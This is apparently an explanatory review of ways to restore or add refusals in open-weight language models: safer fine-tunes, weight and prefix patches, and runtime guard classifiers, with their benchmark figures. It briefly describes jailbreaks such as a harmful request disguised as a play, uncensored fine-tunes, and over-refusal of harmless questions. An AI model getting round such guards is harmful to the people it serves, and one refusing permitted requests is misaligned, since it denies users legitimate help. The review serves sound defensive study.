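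The kind of harmless example used in training probably matters. SafePath, another method for R1 models, trains them to begin with a short safety reminder. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that SafePath also mixes harmless data into the training, but its over-refusal rate was still 41.2%, compared with 36.4% for STAR-1 in the same test. Harmless mathematics problems, for example, may teach a model very little about which questions about bleach are safe to answer.

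### A company's own version

Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI security products, published a safer fine-tune of the distilled 8B model on 31 January 2025, well before the academic groups. It attacked the model to find weaknesses, then generated 51,000 training prompts covering more than 1,500 kinds of harm. The company reports that overall risk fell by 47%, insecure code by 77% and harmful information, such as help with planning crimes, by 99%. It also reports that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 44.71 to 46.43.

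All these figures are self-reported. The risk scores come from Enkrypt AI's own testing product and leaderboard, and the company recommends using the model with its guardrails. The announcement gives no over-refusal rate, so a 99% reduction is hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would score even better.

### Computing power, and the tie to one model

Training can take little compute. Wang and colleagues trained an 8B model in 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards, or six card-hours. Preparing the data takes more. For their dataset, STAR-1, the full R1 first had to write some 41,000 responses and GPT-4o had to mark them. For SafeChain, the 70B model wrote 250,000 responses, of which Jiang and colleagues kept 40,000. Later users can skip this stage because both datasets are public, though Wang and colleagues released STAR-1 for non-commercial research only, which would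 rule out the shop.

Costs rise steeply with model size. Sun and colleagues trained their smaller models on eight graphics cards but used 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips for the full R1. A hobbyist can make a safer 8B model, but only a company or a well-funded laboratory can make a safer version of the largest open models.

Microsoft and Huawei both made versions of R1 that were meant to be safer, but with different aims. Microsoft AI's *MAI DS R1* was trained on 110,000 examples about safety and refusals, plus about 350,000 on topics with reported biases, partly so that it would answer questions R1 had blocked. Huawei and Zhejiang University made DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei called "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values". Both versions are free to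 download, and TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* lists GitHub among the places that carry Huawei's. Deployers who find a model labelled "safe" on a model hub therefore have to check what its maker meant by the word.

A safer fine-tune is a new set of weights for one model. The model card for *RealSafe-R1-7B* names a single parent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Anyone running the 8B model needs a different download, and RealSafe-R1 has no version for models other than R1. The next section discusses whether a small patch can get round this. A safer version also falls out of use when its parent does. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider there has served Microsoft's safer version of R1 since 12 December 2025.

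Safety training data are easier to reuse on other models than fine-tuned weights are. Wang and colleagues also trained three ordinary chat models on STAR-1, which raised their safety rates by an average of 10.7 points, or 14.3 points when the reasoning was removed from the examples. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the R1 models, making them 18.5 points less safe. Anyone reusing a dataset on a new model may therefore have to adapt it to the way that model writes.

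The shop might not need a safer fine-tune. Without any training, Jiang and colleagues raised the distilled 7B model's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 99.7% by forcing it to leave its chain of thought empty. This removes the reasoning that R1 models are designed to do, and they did not measure over-refusal. But questions about deliveries and limescale rarely need a long chain of thought, so an ordinary chat model with its own safety training may be the simplest choice.

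### What the tests leave out

The most important omission is that neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether their finished models would keep refusing harmful requests after further training. A deployer may well train the model further, for instance to teach it a product catalogue. That could weaken the refusals, since the 70B model lost some of its parent's safety through training that had nothing to do with harmful requests.

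The attacks in the tests are also fairly simple. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeChain's evaluation used only single questions in English. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests a harder case, in which the harmful request is split across a long document and the model has to piece it together. Models trained with STAR-1 and SafePath responded safely every time when the harmful request was stated outright, but less reliably when they had to infer it.

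A safe answer can also follow unsafe reasoning, which R1 models display to the user. Sun and colleagues graded the answers and the reasoning separately. The 7B model trained on STAR-1 gave safe answers 93.5% of the time, but its reasoning was rated safe only 45.4% of the time.

Finally, other models do most of the grading. Jiang and colleagues checked Llama Guard against 272 human judgements and found that it agreed with 88.2% of them, more than any of the three alternatives they tried. That is good enough to show a jump of 40 points, but not to settle a difference of two or three points. They used Llama Guard to select SafeChain's examples as well as to grade the resulting models, so its blind spots would affect both.

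### Safer versions of the 2026 models

All these fine-tunes are of models from early 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed. Research on the methods continues. For example, *Safety for Whom?* describes ThinkSafe, in which the model being made safer generates its own refusals and a guard model filters them. But much of the testing in 2026 still uses the distilled R1 models.

A web search in October 2026 found one safer fine-tune of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek V4 or Qwen3.5, four of the leading open-weight lines. The search was brief and did not include Xiaomi's MiMo models, so others may exist. *Aesop v1*, by the developer cfontes, is described as a "safety-aligned" adaptation of GLM-5.2. In a test of 100 prompts, cfontes reports, it refused all 50 harmful requests and answered 97–98% of the harmless ones. The model card gives no refusal figures for the original GLM-5.2, so it is unclear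 whether the fine-tune improved anything. The second stage of training used 897 pairs of answers and rewarded the helpful answer in each pair over a hedged or low-value one. That could reduce over-refusal but is an odd way to strengthen refusals. Even the compressed version takes up about 383 gigabytes, far more than a small organization could run.

For current open models, more of the visible effort goes into safeguards that run outside the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French developer Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Unlike the makers of such a guard, RealSafe-R1's developers would have to generate new examples, or at least train and test again, for each model they wanted to cover.

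## Can one small patch restore safety to many fine-tunes?

A safer fine-tune addresses only one model, but a popular open-weight model has hundreds of derivatives. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted 845 fine-tunes and 617 adapters of Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest models, on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nobody is likely to build a safer version of each one, but if the same small patch worked on all of them, one author could make them all safer.

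### How innocent training weakens refusals

Some of these descendants may need a patch even though nobody meant to make them unsafe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly. These datasets are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The team then gave the models 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Both models had become more willing to help with harmful requests. The effect was smaller than when the team deliberately trained them on harmful examples, but people who fine-tune on innocent data have no reason to look for it.

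Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may overwrite some of what the model learned in its safety training, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and caution may also conflict. If the shop that sells cleaning products fine-tunes a model on its catalogue, every training example ends in a helpful answer, so a model that never refuses scores well. RealSafe-R1 had the opposite problem, because all its training examples ended in refusals.

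Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reviewed the research, ran their own tests, and found that training only on harmless examples can still compromise the safety of an instruction-tuned model. They prefer the term "drift" because further training can also make a model refuse too much.

### An audit of public fine-tunes

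Researchers usually study this problem on fine-tunes they have made themselves, but Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested models that other people had published. They compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B, each with its family's instruct model (the official instruction-tuned release), for a total of 14 models.

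They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total and combined the results into four scores. The safety score measures how well a model resists harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the cyber score measures how well it resists requests for help with hacking. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers. The last score covers knowledge and reasoning. All four run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

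The table gives each model's difference from its instruct model, in points, so a minus sign always means worse.

| Model | What it is | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base model, before instruction tuning | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Chat model trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
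| Instruct-v2-FC | Writes commands for other software | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assesses cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Uncensored model | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Writes commands for other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | General instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
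| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Chat model trained on "harm data" | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Runtime guard | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Writes commands for other software | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

On average across the four scores, the Llama models were 4.2 points below their instruct model and the Qwen models were 7.7 points below theirs. The Llama models lost 4.9 points on safety. On average, the Qwen models lost no points on safety but lost 20.1 on over-refusal.

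Some of the most striking rows are poor evidence about fine-tuning. The worst Llama "fine-tune" is actually the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse and so had no refusals to lose. Han and Takahashi included it deliberately to see whether their patch would help such a model, but including it inflates the average loss.

Aegis and code-instruct may belong with the base model. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer are from the instruct model's. The distance is 18.3% for the base model, Aegis and code-instruct, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. Aegis and code-instruct most likely come from the base model and never had Meta's safety training. Aegis also behaves like a base model. When asked for the cartoon character Pikachu's date of birth, it produced an unrelated question about the next full moon. Without these three models, the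 average safety loss in the Llama family falls from 4.9 points to 0.9, and one of the five remaining models is uncensored.

The Qwen rows also need careful interpretation. DynaGuard's low over-refusal score is unsurprising because it is a guard model, not a chat model. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so it probably declines more requests of every kind.

Sushi-Coder is a much better example of what Qi and colleagues described. It lost 13.5 points on safety and 15.8 on cyber after its developer trained it on programming problems. Han and Takahashi also tested a few larger models. One of them, LeetCoder, a programming fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber. Its middle-layer weights differ from the instruct model's by only 0.2%, so it almost certainly started with Meta's safety training. But Vikhr-Instruct, a fine-tune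 for general instructions, was 6.2 points safer than its instruct model. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals badly, but in this sample it often didn't.

The sample isn't representative either, because Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation, which are rare. They used an AI judge to check 1,298 model cards, and it found a safety aim or safety measure in only 147.

The tests may also miss some of the damage. Every model received a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and some might refuse less often without it. The uncensored Llama-3.2-1B lost only 1.9 points on safety, and an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points higher than the instruct model. Either these two models are mislabeled as uncensored or the safety score is a rough measure.

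### A patch in front of the prompt

One way to patch a model is to leave its weights alone and add something to its input. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, do this with a learned prefix. Before a language model does anything else with a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The patch consists of 50 extra embeddings that go in front of the user's. They correspond to no actual words, because training sets the numbers directly. It minimises the same loss as for a safer fine-tune, except that it changes the patch and leaves the model's weights, θ, fixed:

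L(P) = − Σ log p(y | [P; E]; θ)

- P is the patch, a table with 50 rows.
- E stands for the embeddings of the user's prompt, and [P; E] is the patch followed by the prompt.
- y is a safe answer, which the team gets from a safer reference model.
- Σ adds up the terms for all the training examples.

A second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the original model. It trains the patch to raise the probability of the safe answer more than that of the unsafe one.

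For Llama-2-7B, the patch consists of 50 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, or 204,800 numbers in total. This is equivalent to about 0.003% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion weights. The patch file takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

Arif and colleagues tested the patch on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, generating 25 answers to each. Without the patch, Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic answer to 99.2% of the prompts. The patch cut this to 12.5%, below the reference model's 46.7%. For Llama-3-8B the rate fell less, from 98.3% to 45.8%. They also compared the patch, a prefix, with a conventional adapter of 40 million parameters. The adapter reduced toxicity slightly more (73% versus 69%) but slowed the model down by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix.

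Their results for refusals are harder to trust. They report that the patch cut compliance with harmful requests from 68–70% to zero in three models they had trained on harmless instructions. But in all three cases, the patched model and the reference model have the same perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is) to four decimal places. Two models that write their own refusals are unlikely to match so exactly, so the table may contain a mistake. They also don't report how often these patched models refuse harmless requests.

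Arif and colleagues train a new prefix for each model rather than applying one patch to many. For Llama-2-7B, this took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics card. They can reuse the reference model, even to patch models from another family. Answers from Aya-23, a multilingual model, worked well for patching Llama-2 and Llama-3. But prefixes for different problems combine badly. When the team averaged a patch against toxic text with one against gender bias, the model gave a toxic answer to every test prompt, as it had with no patch.

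### Patches that move between fine-tunes

RESTA, a method from 2024, produces a patch that people can reuse across a family. It needs the aligned model, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a copy of that model with its safety training undone. The difference between their weights is a safety vector, δ, and the user adds some of it to a fine-tune:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe

θ_patched = θ_fine-tune + γδ

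The number γ sets the patch's strength, and Han and Takahashi used 0.5. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the aligned model and 0.26 in the unsafe copy. Then δ is 0.04 for that weight, and the patch adds half of that, 0.02, to the same weight in every fine-tune, without any retraining. The drawback is that δ can be as large as the model itself, because it contains a number for every weight it changes.

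The Safety Direction Adapter is also reusable but much smaller. While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and harmful prompts tend to produce different lists from harmless ones. Han and Takahashi run about 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones through the instruct model and record each layer's list at the end of every prompt. For each layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful average and scale the difference to a length of one. They call this the safety direction, v. Computing it for every layer takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card and involves no training.

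The patch then strengthens whatever a layer writes along that direction:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

- W is a matrix of weights that produces part of a layer's output.
- vᵀW is the part of W that contributes to the output along v.
- λ is the strength, 0.2 for the small models.
- ΔW is the change that the patch adds to W.

If the output of W measures 3 along the safety direction, the patch adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, raising it to 3.6. It doesn't change the other directions. This is meant to make the model react more strongly to signs of harm and therefore refuse more readily. In a fine-tune, the 20% boost is only approximate, because the patch stores numbers from the instruct model's weights and fine-tuning has changed those weights.

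The patch is small because ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns has 16.8 million entries, but its rank-1 update needs only 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,240 numbers. The update also fits the standard file format for adapters.

### How much safety comes back

Han and Takahashi added their patch to all eight Llama models. They also applied RESTA and SafetyLock to the same models. SafetyLock also uses directions from the aligned model, but adds them to the layers' outputs while the model runs. The table shows average scores.

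| | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tunes without a patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With the Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |

The fine-tunes had lost 4.2 points overall, and the adapter restored 2.3 of them (55%). On safety, they had lost 4.9 points and the adapter added 8.5 (173% of the loss), which put them 3.5 points above the instruct model. On cyber, it restored 2.9 of the 4.8 points lost. It restored none of the 9.5 points lost on knowledge, which is unsurprising for a patch that targets refusals.

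RESTA did as well as the adapter overall. It improved safety less, by 5.9 points, but it slightly reduced over-refusal, while the adapter slightly increased it. RESTA might therefore suit a shop whose customers often ask harmless questions about hazardous products such as bleach. SafetyLock did about as well as RESTA on safety but nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered.

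The comparison probably favors the adapter slightly, because Han and Takahashi derived its directions from prompts in the same benchmarks they used for testing. They kept the two sets of prompts separate, but RESTA and SafetyLock relied on their own developers' data.

The patch raised the Qwen models' overall score by 2.8 points, or 36% of the 7.7 points they had lost. The gain came from the safety score, which rose by 3.5 points, and the cyber score, which rose by 9.0, although neither had fallen much. The models' main fault was over-refusal, which the patch made 1.9 points worse. Han and Takahashi also tried a cruder version that used a single direction for all layers at full strength. It raised the cyber score by 26.8 points but cut the share of harmless requests the models answered from 26.3% to 4.6%.

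Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. In the Llama family, the biggest overall gains went to Aegis (6.5 points) and the base model (6.1), neither of which is a good example of safety lost in fine-tuning. Code-instruct, Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP_Agent got worse by one to two points. Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder seem to need the patch most, since they are the two clearest cases of ordinary training weakening refusals, but they gained a disappointing 0.1 points each. Their refusals may have improved by more than that, because the overall score also drops when over-refusal increases.

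It is also hard to tell in advance which models the patch will help. Han and Takahashi found that safety notes on model cards were a poor guide, and that the similarity between a fine-tune's refusal direction and the instruct model's did not predict the patch's effect either.

### Larger models and unreliable judges

Models with one or two billion weights are tiny by current standards, so the tests on larger models matter more to most deployers. Han and Takahashi applied the patch at a strength of 0.4 to four relatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B.

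| Average change with the patch | Safety | Cyber | Over-refusal | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B family | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B family | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The 8B models recovered only 10% of their overall loss. The 27B models became safer but slightly worse overall, because they refused more harmless requests and answered fewer questions correctly.

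Building the patch from different harmless prompts may reduce over-refusal. The original prompts came from tests of over-refusal and knowledge, so subtracting them to get the safety direction may have pushed the patch away from the behaviour those tests reward. Han and Takahashi replaced them with everyday instructions from Alpaca and tried the new patch on two models that had done badly with the old one. On over-refusal, Vikhr-Instruct went from losing 4.8 points to gaining 1.2, and hh_harmful went from losing 4.2 to gaining 4.5, though hh_harmful's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. These results are promising, but they cover only two small models, and nobody has reported the same test at 27B.

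A more basic problem is that the measured safety gains depend on which AI model judges the answers. Three models judged every answer, and the majority decided. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, less than the 25% expected if each had picked at random between two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept". Han and Takahashi also recalculated the results with one judge at a time, leaving out a few models whose scores were unstable. For the Llama-3.2-1B family, the safety gain was 12.1 points with the Qwen judge, but there was a loss of 0.1 points with either the Llama or the Gemma judge.

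Some of the labels are clearly wrong. In one case, the majority labeled an answer a successful attack even though it began with an apology and a refusal. Han and Takahashi acknowledge these problems and ask readers to treat the point values as indicating only direction. They did not have people check the labels, so even the direction of their strongest result, a gain of 8.5 points, is uncertain.

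### Using such a patch

A deployer has to know which family a model belongs to, because the patch works only within one family. The refusal directions of Llama and Qwen models are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about −0.05 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The patch may not fit every model within a family either. Han and Takahashi could attach only some of it to one Qwen3.5-27B fine-tune, because its maker had cut parts out of the model. But the gains for the base model and Aegis suggest that a fine-tune doesn't need to have started from the instruct model.

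There is too little evidence to rely on the patch against a determined attacker. Han and Takahashi tested it with fixed prompts and make no claim about attackers who adapt to it or have access to the weights. Arif and colleagues tried adaptive jailbreaks on their prefix and report that the patched models resisted them as well as the reference models did. But Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, so success against one kind of attack is weak evidence that a defence will work against others.

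Han and Takahashi also warn that people can misuse a published safety direction, and they plan to release their adapters in stages, with a review for misuse. This is a sensible precaution, but well-meaning deployers who could benefit from the patch will find it harder to get.

For any important use, they advise deployers to test a model with and without the patch before releasing it, and to treat an untested patch as a stopgap. The shop can't run thousands of benchmark prompts, but the owner could write a few dozen questions, some about making toxic gas and some about avoiding it, and compare the model's answers with and without the patch.

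## How does a runtime guard work, and how reliable is it?

A runtime guard reads only text, so unlike a safety patch, it works with any chat model. Most guards are language models, often small ones, fine-tuned to classify messages instead of answering them.

### One message, two checks

Suppose the shop that sells cleaning products has installed a guard, and a customer types a question into the chat. The shop's application first puts the message into the guard's template, a fixed text that describes the task and marks where the customer's words begin and end. The guard then classifies the message. If the message passes, the application sends it to the chat model, perhaps with a few pages from the shop's catalogue.

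The guard also checks the chat model's answer before the customer sees it. For this check, it needs the question as well as the answer, because "Yes, you can use both together" may be fine for two brands of soap but dangerous for bleach and a toilet cleaner.

Checking the prompt stops a harmful request before the chat model generates an answer. Checking the answer catches requests that looked innocent, such as the play jailbreak, if the answer contains a recipe. It can also catch dangerous answers to ordinary questions. A deployer can install either check alone, which halves the extra computing.

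The guard only produces a verdict, and the deployer's settings determine what happens next. The application can block the message and show a standard reply, have the answer rewritten (for example, by asking the chat model to try again without the dangerous part), or let the message through and log it for the deployer to read later. The deployer also needs a rule for when the guard crashes or returns something other than a verdict. The application can then either let messages through unchecked or block them, which makes the chatbot unusable until the guard is working again.

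### From text to a verdict

Llama Guard 3 is a typical guard with fixed categories. According to the *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, Meta fine-tuned an 8B Llama model to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, to list which of 14 hazard categories it violates. The categories include violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons.

The probability that the guard gives to "unsafe" at the start of its reply can serve as a score, s, and the deployer picks a threshold, t:

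s = P("unsafe" comes first | template and conversation)

flag the text if s ≥ t

Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.97 to a blunt request for a toxic gas recipe, 0.60 to the same request disguised as a play, and 0.40 to a customer's question about which products never to mix. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags both harmful requests and passes the harmless question. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch more disguised requests, the guard also flags the harmless question. At 0.7, it misses the request disguised as a play.

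Testers describe this trade-off with a few standard measures:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- **F1** combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Most published comparisons use F1, which doesn't show whether a guard tends to miss harmful texts or flag harmless ones. A guard with 95% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of about 74 out of 100. Swapping the two percentages gives the same F1, but the guard then misses 5% of harmful texts instead of 40%.

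Alibaba's Qwen3Guard offers a coarser version of the threshold. It labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the deployer chooses whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples for training, the developers trained some models to flag more and others to flag less, then used the texts on which the models disagreed.

Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on which mode it runs in. In the developers' own tests, published in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B version in strict mode had an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, and 68.8 on OpenAI's more permissive moderation set. In loose mode it scored 76.0 and 81.3. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt tests uses the better mode's score on each test, a choice a deployer can't make with live traffic. Either mode alone averages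 about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that PolyGuard, an older rival, averaged on the same tests.

### Checking an answer as it appears

Chat windows usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a guard can only check the finished answer, the deployer must either make customers wait or let them read unchecked text.

One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it arrives. It has two classification heads, small extra layers that turn the guard's internal numbers into a probability for each label. One head checks the customer's prompt and the other checks every new token of the answer. The guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so a single suspicious token can't stop the answer.

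Training such a guard requires a label for every token, and people find it hard to say exactly where an answer turns harmful. So the developers cut each unsafe answer off after every token and had several models continue it. They marked the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations turned out badly and a larger model also judged the text so far to be unsafe.

In the developers' own test, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence human annotators had picked for about 86% of 813 answers. Long chains of thought were harder. In 569 samples that included the reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Its F1 score was about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole answers.

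*SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the chat model writes the next one, and the customer sees only sentences that have passed. This is a compromise between checking every token, which means running the guard very often and on unfinished sentences, and checking the whole answer, which happens too late to interrupt it. The shop's answers about limescale are probably short enough that waiting for the whole answer does no harm.

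### A policy the deployer writes

The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, read the deployer's written policy along with each message and apply it instead of fixed categories. The shop's policy might forbid instructions for producing toxic gas, including in fiction, and explicitly allow advice on which chemicals not to mix.

According to the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the guard reasons before it gives a verdict, and the deployer can read the reasoning to see why it flagged a message. OpenAI advises against showing that reasoning to ordinary users. The deployer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how long users can wait.

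The larger model has 117 billion weights and needs an H100, an expensive data-centre graphics card. The smaller one has 21 billion and responds faster. Either may be much larger than the chatbot it protects, which may have only eight billion weights. The model card gives no accuracy scores, and any score would depend on the policy as well as the model. For example, if the owner forgets to mention fiction in the policy, the play may get through.

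### Small heads on an existing guard

The Chinese company Ant Group released SingGuard-NSFA in July 2026 to protect agents, which are AI systems that can run code, edit files or use other software. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes how the developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to recognise threats such as stolen passwords and destructive commands, then froze the weights and trained a separate classification head for each of seven kinds of risk.

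A head takes the list of numbers that the frozen model has produced by the last token of a text. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes:

h = ReLU(W₁e + b₁)

z = W₂h + b₂

- e is the list of numbers, or embedding, which summarises the whole text.
- W₁ and b₁ reduce it to 64 numbers, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero.
- W₂ and b₂ turn those 64 numbers into two, one for "risk" and one for "no risk", which the guard converts into a probability.

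For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a head has only about 262,000 weights. All the heads use the same embedding, so the slow step of computing it happens once, however many heads there are. The developers measured 45 to 57 milliseconds per sample, and going from five heads to 50,000 added nine milliseconds. To cover a new risk, someone can train one more head without changing the others.

The developers also trained heads for Llama Guard 3. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that the heads raised that guard's F1 by 17.6 points on the developers' multilingual test of user requests. Heads are therefore promising for outsiders, who could extend a popular guard without replacing it. But a head works only with the guard whose embeddings it was trained on, much as a safety patch works only with one family of models.

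The 17.6 points also come from the developer's own test, which favours the heads. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 mainly to detect harmful content, so it started with little training on most of these threats. The team also made its test prompts in much the same way as its training prompts, although it used different instructions and removed near-duplicates. Help Net Security reports a single-digit gain on requests adapted from five public datasets. That figure is probably a better guide to what a deployer would see.

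### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a guard checks 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. The guard makes few mistakes per harmless prompt, but there are 99 times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. In general:

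precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 17%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, which seems more likely for a shop that sells cleaning products, fewer than 2% of flagged prompts would be harmful at the 5% false-positive rate.

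Published scores don't show this because test sets contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does. Meta reports a recall of 94.3%, a false-positive rate of 5.7% and a precision of 95.2% for Llama Guard 3 on Meta's internal English prompts. The formula implies that about 55% of those prompts were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 14%.

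Some evidence from real traffic supports this, though it comes from developers of competing guards. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a test that the developers of Bielik Guard, another Polish guard, ran on messages from real users. Only 11.4% of the alarms from the smallest Qwen3Guard were correct, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard. *Baszta* estimates that a few percent of those messages were harmful.

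The 5% in the example may be too low. *Exstill* (2026), which also promotes its makers' own guards, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content from public benchmarks. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, as with the over-refusal rates on XSTest.

If the shop gets 200 messages a day, the guard in the example will raise about 12 alarms, and about two of them will be right. The owner can read 12 messages a day, but she may stop reading carefully after a few weeks of mostly innocent ones. An alarm also doesn't prove that a customer meant harm. A polite standard reply with a link to the product's safety instructions does little damage when the alarm is false. Banning everyone who triggers an alarm would mostly punish innocent people, many of whom probably asked how to use bleach safely.

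A slower check on the flagged messages can remove some of the false alarms. If it cleared 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the correct ones, 81 of the remaining 180 alarms would be correct, or 45%. It would add little computation because it would run on only 585 of 10,000 messages. The two checks may well make the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

Some evidence suggests that software can spot a guard's errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. On datasets the predictors had not seen, the most consistent methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict. They helped less when the guard itself was more accurate.

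### When the application adds documents

Many applications look up relevant documents and add them to the customer's message, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The shop's chatbot does this when it consults the catalogue. Adding harmless documents shouldn't change whether a guard judges a request harmful, but *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that it often does.

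The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, Oracle and other institutions, collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each one. They ran each guard on each request with and without the passages, and counted how often the verdict flipped. To test how the guards check answers, they used answers from eight models and changed only whether the guard was given the passages alongside the request.

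The tests covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two general gpt-oss models, which were instructed to act as guards. The tests didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, so the results don't apply directly to it.

| | Prompt checks | Answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 6,795 requests | 54,179 answers |
| Verdicts that flipped, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 that the team checked by hand |

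Llama Guard 4 was the least stable at checking prompts. Its verdict flipped on 24% of the requests, and about nine in ten of those flips were from right to wrong. It was the most stable of the three Llama Guards at checking answers, so a guard that does well at one job may not do well at the other.

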